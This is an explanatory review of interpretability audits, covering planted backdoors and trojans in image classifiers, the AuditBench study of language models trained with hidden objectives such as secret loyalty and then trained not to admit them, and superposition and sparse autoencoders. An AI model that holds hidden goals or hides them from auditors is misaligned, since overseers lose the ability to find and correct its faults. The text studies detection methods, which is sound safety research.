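In 2019, Olah's Clarity team at OpenAI turned this idea into an "auditing game", described in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*. One researcher alters a network, for instance so that it classifies any image containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another researcher receives only the altered network and has to work out exactly what changed, using interpretability tools and without looking at the images it gets wrong. The aim was to develop tools that catch problems reliably, without inspectors having to "get lucky".

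The post gives no scores. About a year later, Daniel Filan wrote in a review on the Alignment Forum that it would be good to learn how successful the auditors had been. The published evidence comes from other groups, who divided the job into separate tasks. Before an inspector can diagnose a fault, she has to notice that something is wrong with the network, find the inputs or components involved, and confirm her suspicion. A tool can help a lot with one of these tasks and not at all with the others.

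### Noticing that a network is unusual

Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, collected 24 abnormal versions of ResNet-50 and compared them with 12 normal ones that differed only in their random starting points. Ten of the 24 came from training methods that usually lower accuracy noticeably, such as adding heavy noise to the training pictures. An engineer would spot most of these from their test scores. The other 14 had subtler faults:

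- Six had a backdoor, a small pattern of pixels that makes the network misclassify any image containing it.
- Four had trained on photographs of which some, or all, had the number of the correct class written in a corner.
- Three had never seen any pictures of one particular class.
- One had trained on photographs with blurred faces.

The researchers tested four kinds of attribution map and one kind of feature visualisation, the caricature. To make a caricature of a photograph $x$, a program optimises a new image $x'$ so that its activations in a chosen layer $f_\ell$ align with those of the photograph:

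$$\text{caricature}(x) = \arg\max_{x'} \; f_\ell(x') \cdot f_\ell(x)$$

The result exaggerates whatever the layer responds to in the photograph. If $z$ is the picture that a method produces for the suspect network, and $z_1, \dots, z_{12}$ are the pictures for the normal networks, the anomaly score is

$$A = \frac{\tfrac{1}{12}\sum_i d(z, z_i)}{\text{average of } d(z_i, z_j) \text{ over all pairs of normal networks}}$$

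where $d$ is a computed measure of how different two images look to people. A score well above 1 means that the suspect differs from the normal networks more than they differ from one another. Denain and Steinhardt averaged the score over 50 photographs and counted a network as detected if its average was higher than that of every normal network.

Each method detected at least nine of the ten starkly abnormal networks. The subtle faults were much harder:

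| Method | Backdoor (6 networks) | Written class number (4) | Missing class (3) | Blurred faces (1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Caricatures | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

An inspector who used both caricatures and integrated gradients would have flagged all ten networks with backdoors or written numbers, which supports using several tools. But no method flagged any of the other four. Denain and Steinhardt suggest that leaving out a class hardly changes the features a network learns, because classes share most of them. For example, a network trained without images of academic gowns still needs detectors for cloth and faces.

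### Locating the inputs that cause trouble

Next, each method had to separate 40 ordinary images from 40 on which the abnormal network misbehaves. The measure was the probability that a method gives a random image from the second group a higher anomaly score than a random ordinary image, so guessing would give 0.5. More than half the results were between 0.4 and 0.6, which is indistinguishable from guessing.

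Integrated gradients had flagged only one of the six backdoored networks in the detection test, yet it now scored at least 0.94 on all of them. The photographs in the detection test did not contain the trigger, so the networks processed them more or less normally, and the maps looked normal too. An attribution map shows a trigger only if the image contains one. Caricatures had flagged all six networks, but only those from the deepest of the seven layers separated the images at all well. The backdoor training had evidently changed how the networks represent ordinary photographs, which is enough to raise suspicion but not to identify the flaw.

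Denain and Steinhardt designed these tests to be easy. Real networks differ in far more than their random starting points, and half of the backdoors came from tampering with 30 to 50 per cent of the training data. They therefore treat a failure as strong evidence against a method and a success as weak evidence for it, a view I mostly share.

No person judged the pictures. A person might notice a small but revealing detail, such as a faint numeral in the corner of a caricature, even if it adds little to a computed distance.

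### Confirming a suspicion

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) studies networks with faults closer to those that occur by accident. Its motivating example is an engineer who receives a network for diagnosing arthritis from knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's printed tag. The researchers trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs. They added a spurious signal (a tag, stripes or a blurred background) to the images in one class. They counted a network as faulty only if adding the signal to other images switched the network's label to that class more than 85 per cent of the time.

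Saliency maps highlighted the tag when the researchers gave a faulty network a tagged image. For hand X-rays, the simplest kind of map had a similarity of 0.65 to an ideal map that marks only the tag, but maps from sound networks, which ignored the tag, still reached 0.56. On dog photographs, the sound network's map was closer to the ideal than the faulty network's, at 0.76 against 0.71. Such maps tend to mark edges anyway, and a printed tag has plenty of them. An engineer who suspected the tag and checked it this way would have wrongly concluded that a sound network relied on it.

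Concept activation vectors, the method in which users define a concept with their own pictures, gave fewer false alarms. They revealed a reliance on tags or stripes if the researchers tested for them. When the researchers tested only legitimate medical concepts, faulty and sound networks had scores too similar to tell apart. None of the methods was reliable for the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it.

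Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and the researchers warned only some participants about possible spurious signals. These are the median answers:

| Explanation shown | Sound network, no warning | Faulty network, no warning | Sound network, warning | Faulty network, warning |
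|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Saliency maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and the concept scores rated the faulty network negatively. Without a warning, the explanations lowered the median rating from 4 to 3, but 3 is the middle of the scale and hardly amounts to catching a fault. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches a more hopeful conclusion, that some explanations may be effective for unknown signals when researchers measure them in a way that is comparable across methods.

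### Naming the trigger

Identifying a network's fault is harder than detecting that it has one. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 trojans, or backdoors, in a ResNet-50, using triggers that a person can recognise. Some triggers were patches, such as a smiley emoji that makes the network label any picture "bullfrog". Others were styles, such as a jellybean texture that makes it label a picture of a piggy bank "ruler". The rest were real objects, such as a fork that makes it label a picture "cicada".

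Casper and colleagues first tried 16 attribution methods on images that already contained a patch, and most struggled to beat a simple edge detector at marking it. They then tried nine methods that create images from scratch, so they don't need an example of the trigger. For each method, 100 people looked at ten pictures per trojan and picked the trigger from eight options. Another 100 people saw the pictures from all nine methods together.

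Guessing would give 12.5 per cent. The best single method reached 49 per cent. After the same correction for guessing as in the Tübingen experiments, this means that inspectors could identify the answer from its pictures in about 42 per cent of cases. The pictures from all nine methods together did slightly better, but not significantly. No method worked for the styles.

The most successful methods mostly came from research on attacking networks. They optimise a patch that changes the network's label for other pictures when pasted onto them, and use an image generator or a collection of real photographs to keep the patch recognisable. Feature visualisation of the target label's output neuron failed with the Fourier method of 2017 but was among the best methods when a small network generated the image, so here too what people could see depended on the choice of prior.

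Pictures of neurons inside the network helped people less than pictures of the output neuron. Casper and colleagues doubled the activation of each neuron in the last layer before the output, picked the ten that raised the target label's score most, and made a picture for each. They think that the network recognises a trigger through a pattern across many neurons, and that most of the ten pictures showed things unrelated to the trojan.

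The participants also had more help than an auditor would get. Every picture had been made for the one label, out of 1,000, that the planted defect affected, and one of the eight options was always correct. An auditor without that help would have to make pictures for all 1,000 labels and notice that the ones for "cicada" looked faintly like cutlery.

A competition the next year came closer to that situation. The organisers published the target labels for four more trojans in the network but kept the triggers secret. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that two of the five entries identified all four triggers: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Two others found three, and one found only the spoon. One of the entries that found all four also set a new record on the original 12 trojans, but styles remained hard to identify.

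Angus Nicolson's complete entry, TextCAVs, shows how far a hypothesis test can go if the list of hypotheses is long enough. It works like this:

1. A language model lists words related to the ImageNet classes.
2. CLIP turns each word into a vector, and a trained linear layer converts that into a direction in the suspect network's activation space.
3. A program measures how strongly a small move in that direction raises the score of the target label, as in the concept test of Kim and colleagues.
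4. It repeats the measurement on a clean network and ranks the words by the difference.

Without the last step, the top of the list would be full of words that belong there for legitimate reasons. Jieun Yun and colleagues, who submitted the other complete entry, also compared the trojaned network with a clean one. This method works very well for anyone who has a clean copy, such as a company checking whether a supplier tampered with a known model, but someone auditing a newly trained network usually has no clean version to compare it with.

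Computer security researchers have run many similar contests, often to test programs instead of human inspectors. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026) lists several, including a series run by NIST, the American standards agency, with 27 tasks on 18 types of model between 2020 and 2024.

### How many units to look at

Even an inspector who would recognise a fault on sight has to look in the right place. Suppose that 5 of a network's 10,000 units carry a fault and she inspects 200 different units at random. Each faulty unit has a 2 per cent chance of being among them, so the chance that she sees at least one is

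$$1 - \frac{\binom{9995}{200}}{\binom{10000}{200}} \approx 1 - 0.98^5 \approx 9.6\%$$

If the inspector might draw the same unit twice, her chance of finding a faulty unit in 200 draws is 9.5 per cent. Without repeats, she would need to inspect about 1,300 units for an even chance and about 3,700 for a 90 per cent chance. If she recognises a faulty unit only half the time she sees one, her chance with 200 units falls to about 5 per cent.

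Ranking the units can greatly improve the odds of finding a faulty one. If each of five faulty units has an independent 20 per cent chance of being ranked in the top 200, an inspector who examines those 200 will see at least one with a probability of $1 - 0.8^5$, or 67 per cent. But it is hard to choose what to rank by. Ranking by difference from a clean network would suit a trojan, but ranking by average effect on accuracy could put a rarely triggered fault near the bottom, which is worse than choosing units at random.

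Clustering helps if the faulty units resemble one another. Suppose a program sorts the 10,000 units into 200 groups and an inspector looks at one unit from each. If the five faulty units form a group of their own, she is certain to see one. If they are scattered over five groups of 50, her chance of seeing one is $1 - 0.98^5$, the same as without clustering. The copyright tags on the horse photographs were a favourable case for clustering because they resembled one another.

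### A chip with no secrets

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) gives a reason to doubt that inspecting every unit would be enough, even though it would solve the sampling problem. Jonas and Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I. Engineers understand this chip completely, so the researchers could check their results against how it actually works. They had the full wiring diagram of its 3,510 transistors and could record all of them at once while the chip booted three video games.

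"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" reports removing transistors one at a time and checking whether each of three games still started. Removing any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and removing any of 1,565 others made no difference. Some transistors were necessary for only one game. These transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that only that game happened to need, so it would be a mistake to call one of them a "Donkey Kong transistor".

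Jonas and Kording also found transistors whose activity closely followed the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although none of the five they show has a direct role in setting it. A mathematical summary of all the activity picked out the chip's clock and the signal for reading and writing memory. These findings were correct but revealed little about how the chip processes information.

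Research on vision networks uses the same tools. Dataset examples resemble the brightness measurements, and deleting a neuron resembles removing a transistor. The comparison is limited because a transistor is a general-purpose switch, while there is good evidence that many neurons in InceptionV1 detect something specific. Jonas and Kording also mention a stricter standard, which is to describe a part so accurately that a synthetic component could replace it. The hand-written curve detectors come close to meeting it. Jonas and Kording add that removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation. The drawn curves roughly met this condition for the curve detectors.

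### Audits of language models

Most recent work on planted faults concerns language models. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025), supplied several techniques that later auditors used. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues made the largest comparison so far in *AuditBench* (2026). They trained 56 versions of a large open model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a country.

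Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and the other half from 40,000 invented documents describing it. The researchers then trained all the models not to admit the behaviour, using either a milder or a stronger method. The inspector was an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, which could chat with the model and use one other tool. At the end it made ten guesses about the behaviour, and another model judged whether any was right.

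| Tool, in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5 |
| Raw text completion, with a helper model writing many prompts | 58.0 |
| Making the model write the user's turn, with a helper | 53.2 |
| Starting the model's answer for it, with a helper | 51.6 |
| Transcripts from an automated auditing program | 30.9 |
| Pushing the model's activations towards "honesty" | 22.3 |

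The three best tools use only the model's behaviour, and without the helper model they were no better than chat. Tools that read or change activations raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models trained on documents and given the milder training against confession, but made almost no difference on models trained on conversations. Sparse autoencoders, which split activations into learned features, helped little on any type of model.

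Part of the problem was how the agent used its tools. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced good evidence when tested alone but didn't help the agent much. The agent used them too little, failed to separate signal from noise, or didn't turn the evidence into a hypothesis. A stronger investigator than Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, might do better. Still, the result is a reason not to judge a tool by the evidence it produces when tested alone.

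### Internals, behaviour and training data

In these experiments, looking inside a network was seldom the best way to find a planted fault. Behavioural tools did best in AuditBench. In the trojan study, visualising neurons inside the network was less useful than optimising an input to produce the wrong label, which requires gradients but no understanding of what any neuron does.

Inspecting the training data might have worked even better. For each trojan triggered by a real object, Casper and colleagues relabelled roughly one training photograph in 1,500. The training set had 1.2 million photographs, so about 800 pictures of forks were labelled "cicada", alongside an average of 1,200 correctly labelled pictures per class. Anyone who scrolled through the "cicada" folder would have noticed the forks within seconds. Raw text completion probably benefits from a similar effect on models trained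 on documents, because it prompts them to continue text like the documents they learned from. It succeeded in over 80 per cent of runs on these models, but helped much less with models trained on conversations.

Auditors don't always have the training data, and a fault may not be visible in it. When Adebayo and colleagues ranked training images by their influence on an answer, the ranking exposed the spurious signal only if they started from an image that contained it. Participants who saw the influential images gave the faulty and sound networks the same median rating. The error in which adding a baseball made a network label a whale as a shark did not come from mislabelled pictures, so looking through the training images of sharks would not have made it obvious.

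### Are planted faults a fair test?

Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. Casper and colleagues note that training on trojans tends to create an unusually strong link between trigger and response, so real debugging could be much harder. The experimenters also choose triggers that people can name. A natural fault might involve a combination of textures that has no name.

In other ways planted faults may be harder to find. The planted link between a fork and a cicada is arbitrary, whereas the link between noodles and woks was easy to guess. Sheshadri and colleagues also trained their models to resist questioning, which few accidental faults would do. A fault that a capable system was hiding might resist far more strongly, and even good results on today's planted faults would then be weak evidence that inspectors could find it. Hubinger's account of the auditing game makes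 a similar exception for systems that actively try to deceive the tools.

The more serious difficulty is that inspectors usually know there is something to find. They keep looking when a real auditor might stop, and if they never receive a sound network, the experiment can't measure how often they would raise false alarms. False alarms matter most when faults are rare. Suppose 1 network in 100 has a certain fault, and an audit detects it half the time but also condemns 5 per cent of sound networks. Among 10,000 networks, the audit would correctly flag 50 and wrongly flag 495, so only about one alarm in eleven would be real. Adebayo and colleagues and Denain and Steinhardt both included sound networks, and the other experiments would be more convincing if they had too.

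### What partial detection is worth

None of these methods comes close to catching every fault. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Olah hoped that even if developers caught only some problems, they could discard a faulty system and train another. Society would also get some idea of how common such problems are as systems become more powerful.

The second benefit depends on knowing the detection rate, which can be estimated from planted faults. If inspectors find 30 per cent of the planted faults and three natural ones, there are probably about ten natural faults in total. This estimate is useful only if natural faults are about as easy to find as planted ones.

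The mulligan is worth less than it may seem. Suppose that half of all training runs produce a faulty network, and the audit catches 30 per cent of those and never condemns a sound one. If developers retrain until a network passes, the chance that the network they release is faulty is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.7}{0.5 \times 0.7 + 0.5} \approx 41\%$$

This is better than 50 per cent and requires only some extra training. But the faults that survive are the ones the audit can't detect, so repeating the same audit won't remove them. Developers who treat a pass as proof of safety and relax their other precautions could easily end up worse off than if they had never run the audit.

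## Superposition and sparse autoencoders: the attempt to list every feature

An inspector could study every neuron in InceptionV1 and still miss something the network detects. Its mixed4c layer has a car detector, but Olah and colleagues found that the next layer spreads the car signal over a number of neurons that mainly seem to detect dogs, instead of using a dedicated car neuron.

Olah and colleagues used the term superposition for the mixing of unrelated features in the same neurons. In their example, the mixing was surprising because the network already had a clean car detector, then combined its output with dog features in the next layer. They suggested that this saves neurons. A later layer can still recover each signal as long as cars and dogs don't appear together.

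Some invented numbers show how this could work. Suppose that four neurons each have an activation of 1 for a different breed of dog, and that a car gives all four an activation of 0.5. A neuron in the following layer can then detect cars by computing

$$c = \max\Big(0,\; \tfrac12(a_1+a_2+a_3+a_4) - \tfrac12\Big)$$

which is 0.5 for a car and 0 for a single dog. (Two dogs of different breeds also give 0.5, so the scheme works badly if they often appear side by side.) An inspector who looked at the photographs that activate each of the four neurons most would see only dogs, because a good picture of a dog always beats a car. She would label all four neurons sensibly, and her catalogue of the layer would contain no car detector.

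### Three features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied superposition in networks small enough to understand fully. Their simplest network takes a list of feature values $x$, squeezes it into a shorter list of numbers, and tries to recover the original:

$$x' = \operatorname{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

Column $i$ of $W$ is the direction that stands for feature $i$. With three features, two dimensions and $b = 0$, the three directions can point 120° apart. Each then has a dot product of 1 with itself and −0.5 with each of the others:

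$$W^\top W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.5 & -0.5\\ -0.5 & 1 & -0.5\\ -0.5 & -0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

If only the first feature is active, the multiplication gives (1, −0.5, −0.5). The ReLU replaces the negative numbers with zero, so the network recovers (1, 0, 0) exactly. If the first two features are active, the multiplication gives (0.5, 0.5, −1) and the network recovers (0.5, 0.5, 0), with both features at half strength. If all three are active, they cancel out and the network outputs (0, 0, 0).

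Whether this arrangement is worthwhile depends on how often features occur together. Suppose that each feature is present with probability $p$, independently of the others. The squared error is 0.5 when two features are present and 3 when all three are, so on average it is

$$3p^2(1-p)\times 0.5 + p^3 \times 3 = 1.5p^2 + 1.5p^3$$

The network could instead give two features a dimension each and always output $p$ for the third, for an average error of $p - p^2$. The two errors are equal at $p = \tfrac13$. Dropping the third feature is much better when features are present half the time, but when they are present 1 per cent of the time, the 120° arrangement has an error about 65 times smaller.

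Elhage and colleagues trained a network to store five features of decreasing importance in two dimensions. When the features were common, the network stored only the two most important, at right angles to each other. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four features as two opposite pairs, and at 90 per cent it arranged all five in a pentagon. Without the ReLU, a network never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions.

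Larger layers have room for far more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The toy networks also developed neurons like the dog neurons in InceptionV1, with a large weight for one main feature and smaller weights for others.

The evidence from real networks is mostly indirect. Later layers detect features that are rarer in photographs, such as floppy ears rather than edges, so the theory predicts more polysemantic neurons in those layers. InceptionV1 does have more of them there. Elhage and colleagues say it is "very unclear" how far their results generalise.

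### The argument for a complete list

If superposition is common, a catalogue of neurons is not a catalogue of what a network detects. Elhage and colleagues wanted a complete list of features because they thought it could support strong claims about safety, including claims about problems that nobody had anticipated. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A network's computation consists of features, which it represents as directions, and of connections between them.
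2. Some method can find all the features.
3. Inspectors can understand each feature on the list.
4. If the features and connections include nothing that could produce a harmful behaviour, the network will not behave in that way.

A complete list of features would solve the problem of unknown unknowns, because inspectors would only have to recognise a fault when they reached it on the list, rather than think of it beforehand. Elhage and colleagues caution that such a list would cover the network's behaviour only "in a sense".

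There is good evidence that networks represent many properties as directions, but the argument needs the much stronger claim that they represent everything relevant to their behaviour this way. The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished what a system represents explicitly from what is tacit in how it works. A chess program may prefer a move because a long search favours it, and perhaps no single part of the program represents the reason. An image classifier doesn't search, but it could have tacit tendencies too. It might favour dog breeds in doubtful cases because thousands of weights each make that choice slightly more likely, without any direction that represents the rule "if in doubt, choose a dog".

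It is also unclear what belongs on the list. If any function of the input counts as a feature, "cat or car" is as good a feature as "cat", and the list never ends. If only properties that people understand count, the list leaves out some of the features most likely to surprise an auditor. Elhage and colleagues mostly think of a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They admit that this definition is slightly circular, and an auditor can't use it to check whether a list is complete.

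A feature's meaning can also depend on where the network uses it. For example, the high-low frequency detectors use the texture-contrast neuron simply as a detector of fine detail. Other parts of a network may hold intermediate results that correspond to nothing in the picture, like a loop counter in a computer program. Someone who named each feature from the photographs that activate it most strongly would capture only part of the meaning of the first kind and would be unable to interpret the second.

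A network can also be harmful even if every feature on the list is harmless. The planted fault that made a classifier label pictures containing a fork "cicada" was a connection between two harmless features. The list would therefore have to include connections too, and two neighbouring layers with 32,000 features each have about a billion possible connections.

These objections apply to using the list as a guarantee, but an incomplete list can still contain an unexpected fault. For finding such faults, whether the available methods recover enough of the existing directions matters more than whether every feature is a direction.

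### Sparse autoencoders

One way to avoid the problem would be to train networks without superposition. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) tried this with language models in *Towards Monosemanticity*, in some cases allowing only one neuron to be active at a time, but the neurons still had several meanings. Bricken and colleagues explain why using the example of a network with a single on-off neuron that must predict the next word in four equally common situations, A, B, C and D, each with a different correct answer.

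If the neuron responds only to A, the network can predict the correct word for A but must split its probability evenly among three words otherwise, for an average loss of $\tfrac34 \ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If the neuron responds to both A and B, the network always splits its probability evenly between two words, for a loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings, even though there is no superposition.

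They then left the language model alone and trained a separate network, a sparse autoencoder, to take its activations apart. For an activation vector $x$, the autoencoder first computes how strongly each feature is present, and then rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum of directions:

$$f_i(x) = \operatorname{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big)_i, \qquad \hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

The directions $d_i$, each of length 1, form the dictionary, which usually has more entries than the layer has neurons. Training adjusts the dictionary, the weights $W_e$ and the constants $b_d$ and $b_e$ to reduce

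$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt vector. The second, an L1 penalty, discourages using many entries at once, and $\lambda$ sets its strength.

The three directions 120° apart show why the penalty helps. A dictionary with four entries, pointing up, down, left and right, could rebuild every vector in the plane exactly. But the second feature, at (−0.5, 0.87), would need 0.5 of "left" and 0.87 of "up", for a total of 1.37. If the dictionary contained the feature's own direction, the total would be 1. When features mostly occur one at a time, the dictionary with the smallest penalty is therefore the one that matches the features.

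The autoencoder's only target is the activation vector, so nobody has to supply a list of concepts. After training, a researcher looks at what activates each dictionary entry and tries to name it. In this respect the method is much closer to feature visualisation than to a linear probe, although the researcher still chooses the layer, the data, the dictionary size and $\lambda$. Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion activation vectors from a layer with 512 neurons and trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 entries.

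### The gaps among the curve detectors

Liv Gorton took the method back to InceptionV1 in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*. She trained dictionaries on the first five layers, with between two and eight times as many entries as neurons. For each entry, she made a feature visualisation and collected photographs from ten levels of activation, since sampling across levels reduces the risk of naming an entry after its most extreme examples.

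When Gorton showed the network drawn curves, some dictionary entries behaved like the ten known curve detectors, and others responded to orientations that those neurons don't cover. The network can evidently detect curves at those orientations too, but it spreads the signal over several neurons.

Gorton's dictionary also split some puzzling neurons into simpler parts. The circuits team could not classify neuron 44 of conv2d1, which the dictionary broke down into features for brightness gradients in various directions, colour contrasts and complex stripe patterns. It split neuron 376 of mixed3b, which prefers boundaries with fur on one side, into a general boundary detector and a detector for boundaries with fur.

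Neuron 359 responds to curves at two very different orientations. The dictionary split it into a detector for each curve and a third entry that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third entry was a failure of the method and trained two more dictionaries with a larger $\lambda$. The double-curve entry became weaker and the single-curve entries became stronger, which supports her suspicion. But the experiment also shows that a neuron's apparent parts depend on $\lambda$, which the researcher chooses.

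The study is good evidence that inspecting neurons one by one misses real features. Its curve results are weaker evidence that dictionaries can find features nobody expects, because researchers already knew where the gaps were. Curve detectors form a regular family, so a missing orientation is easy to notice. An unanticipated fault usually leaves no such gap for researchers to notice.

Gorton describes the paper as a very early report and gives examples without a systematic count. To save computation, she trained on only one of the parallel branches in mixed3a and in mixed3b, assuming that each feature would mostly stay within one branch. Later experiments showed that many features are spread across branches. The entries she had found were still valid, but her dictionaries had missed features that crossed branches. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*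 (2025) also reports examples of superposition across layers, which a dictionary trained on a single layer can't fully represent.

### Dictionaries that change from run to run

Training a sparse autoencoder twice on the same data can produce two different dictionaries, which should not happen if it simply reads off the network's features. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) tested this on language models, changing only the random starting weights. For one layer of Llama 3 8B, dictionaries with 131,000 entries shared only 30 per cent of their features. The problem recurred in three models and several types of autoencoder, although autoencoders with the L1 penalty were more stable than TopK, a popular alternative that keeps only the largest few entries for each vector. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way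 of dividing up the activations, but not an exhaustive list of what the model uses.

There is a more hopeful interpretation. The network may have far more features than the dictionary has entries, so that each run finds a different selection. The formula that ecologists use for counting fish would then give a rough total. For two runs that share 30 per cent of their entries, it is

$$N \approx \frac{131{,}000 \times 131{,}000}{0.3 \times 131{,}000} \approx 437{,}000$$

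This estimate would probably be too low, since rare features are harder to find. But it is meaningless if the unshared entries are arbitrary ways of dividing the same activations, as Paulo and Belrose's conclusion suggests. Training many more dictionaries could help decide between the two explanations, because real features should eventually reappear in other dictionaries.

Vision models have the same problem. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, measured it by pairing the entries of two dictionaries as well as possible and averaging the cosine similarity of the pairs, so that identical dictionaries score 1. They also proposed a remedy, which is to require every entry to stay close to real activations. Their program first sorts the activations into 32,000 clusters and records the centre of each. It then builds the dictionary $D$ as

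$$D = WC + \Lambda$$

where the rows of $C$ are the cluster centres, each row of $W$ contains weights that add up to 1, and $\Lambda$ is a small correction. Every entry is therefore nearly a weighted average of things that the network does with real photographs. These are the results for DINOv2 with 2,000 entries:

| Method | Variation in activations explained (%) | Agreement between runs |
|---|---|---|
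| Sparse autoencoder with L1 penalty | 83.9 | 0.71 |
| TopK sparse autoencoder | 89.5 | 0.54 |
| Semi-NMF, an older factorisation method | 67.4 | 0.93 |
| Archetypal sparse autoencoder with correction | 89.3 | 0.93 |

Fel and colleagues take a score of about 0.5 to mean, as a first approximation, that half the concepts reappear in a second run and the rest are new. An average of 0.54 could instead mean that nearly every concept has only a mediocre match.

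Separate training runs of the archetypal version produce much more similar dictionaries, with almost no loss of accuracy, but this doesn't show that the dictionaries are correct. In the published code, each dictionary starts as a copy of the cluster centres, so runs that use the same centres can't differ much. Averaging may also remove the rare features an auditor wants to find, because a feature that appears in very few photographs hardly affects the centre of a cluster. The averaging in an activation atlas can hide rare features in the same way.

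### Testing dictionaries against known answers

*Archetypal SAE* therefore includes a test in which the researchers knew what the dictionary should contain. They made collages of four objects drawn from a set of 9 to 20, such as different kinds of gem. They passed the collages through a vision model and gave the autoencoder as many entries as there were objects in the set. An object counted as found to the extent that some entry was active when the object was present and inactive when it was absent.

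On DINOv2, the average accuracy was 81 per cent for the TopK autoencoder and 94 per cent for the archetypal one. On SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, the figures were 83 and 96 per cent. The improvement is large, but 81 per cent is less impressive than it sounds. An entry that is never active is right about any one object 80 per cent of the time if each collage has four of 20 possible objects, and 56 per cent of the time if it has four of nine. The test also gives the method the number of features, which nobody knows for a real network.

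A second test looked for directions that certainly matter to a classifier, because its last layer uses them to compute each label's score from the activations. The researchers found the dictionary entry closest to each direction. For ConvNeXt, the average similarity was 0.168 with TopK dictionaries of both 512 and 32,000 entries, and 0.56 with an archetypal dictionary of 32,000 entries.

The TopK result is a reason not to assume that a bigger dictionary is more complete, but it doesn't prove that the dictionary is wrong. If a network recognises rabbits by adding up four features at right angles to each other, the "rabbit" direction has a similarity of only 0.5 to each of them, so even a perfect dictionary of the four would score 0.5.

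The archetypal method, with 16,000 entries, also revealed concepts in DINOv2 that few people would have thought to test for. One was active for barbers but not for their customers, and another was active for the shadows of dogs.

### 32,000 concepts in DINOv2

*Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the largest of these vision studies, doubled the size of the dictionary to 32,000 entries. The team used the archetypal approach to train it on activation vectors from DINOv2, which have 768 dimensions. DINOv2 produces one vector for each image patch and a few extra, and the team allowed eight active entries per vector. The dictionary explains just over 88 per cent of the variation across 1.4 million images.

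They then trained a linear layer for each of three tasks and combined its weights with the dictionary to find which entries matter for that task. In classification, one of the three most important entries for several ImageNet classes, including rabbits and foxes, was active everywhere in the picture except on the animal. When the researchers covered the rabbit, the entry stopped responding to the background. It apparently signals that a rabbit is elsewhere in the picture, rather than just detecting the grass around it. Fel and colleagues call such entries "Elsewhere" concepts.

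A concept test would have missed this, since nobody would have put "not on the rabbit" on a list of concepts. An inspector could also raise a false alarm, because the picture of where the entry is active suggests a familiar fault, reliance on the background. Only the experiment with the covered rabbit shows that this reading is wrong.

The 50 entries most important for separating objects from their surroundings all respond to outlines. The researchers also edited images to remove particular cues and found three main groups of entries for judging distance. One group depends on perspective lines, another on shadows, and the third on sudden changes in fine detail. The third group resembles the high-low frequency detectors. Hundreds of other entries are active only in the extra register vectors, and the ones the researchers examined respond to properties of the whole scene, such as lighting,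 motion blur and lens distortion.

Some results don't fit the theory behind sparse autoencoders well. Three entries were active across the whole dataset and encoded whether a patch was on the left, on the right or at the bottom, so not everything in the network is sparse. Some pairs of entries pointed in nearly opposite directions and had opposite meanings, such as white and black shirts. Other entries formed tight clusters, whereas the theory predicts that directions will be as close to perpendicular as possible, to limit interference.

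The method may account for much of the clustering. In *Archetypal SAE*'s comparison with 2,000 entries, an ordinary TopK dictionary effectively spread over about 142 dimensions by one measure, and an archetypal one over about 6, although both described the same network. An archetypal dictionary's entries have to stay close to averages of real activations, so they will tend to cluster whether or not the network's features do.

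*Into the Rabbit Hull* proposes that concepts in such networks are regions of the activation space instead of directions. On this view, an activation vector is a sum of mixtures, each drawn from one group of concepts, so a patch might be close to "rabbit" among the animals, "brown" among the colours and "fluffy" among the textures. The structure of a transformer makes this plausible, because each attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors and the network adds these outputs together. If the proposal is right, a dictionary of directions can show roughly where the "rabbit" region lies but not where it ends, and testing the concept by pushing activations ever further in one direction would move them out of the region.

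### When more entries don't help

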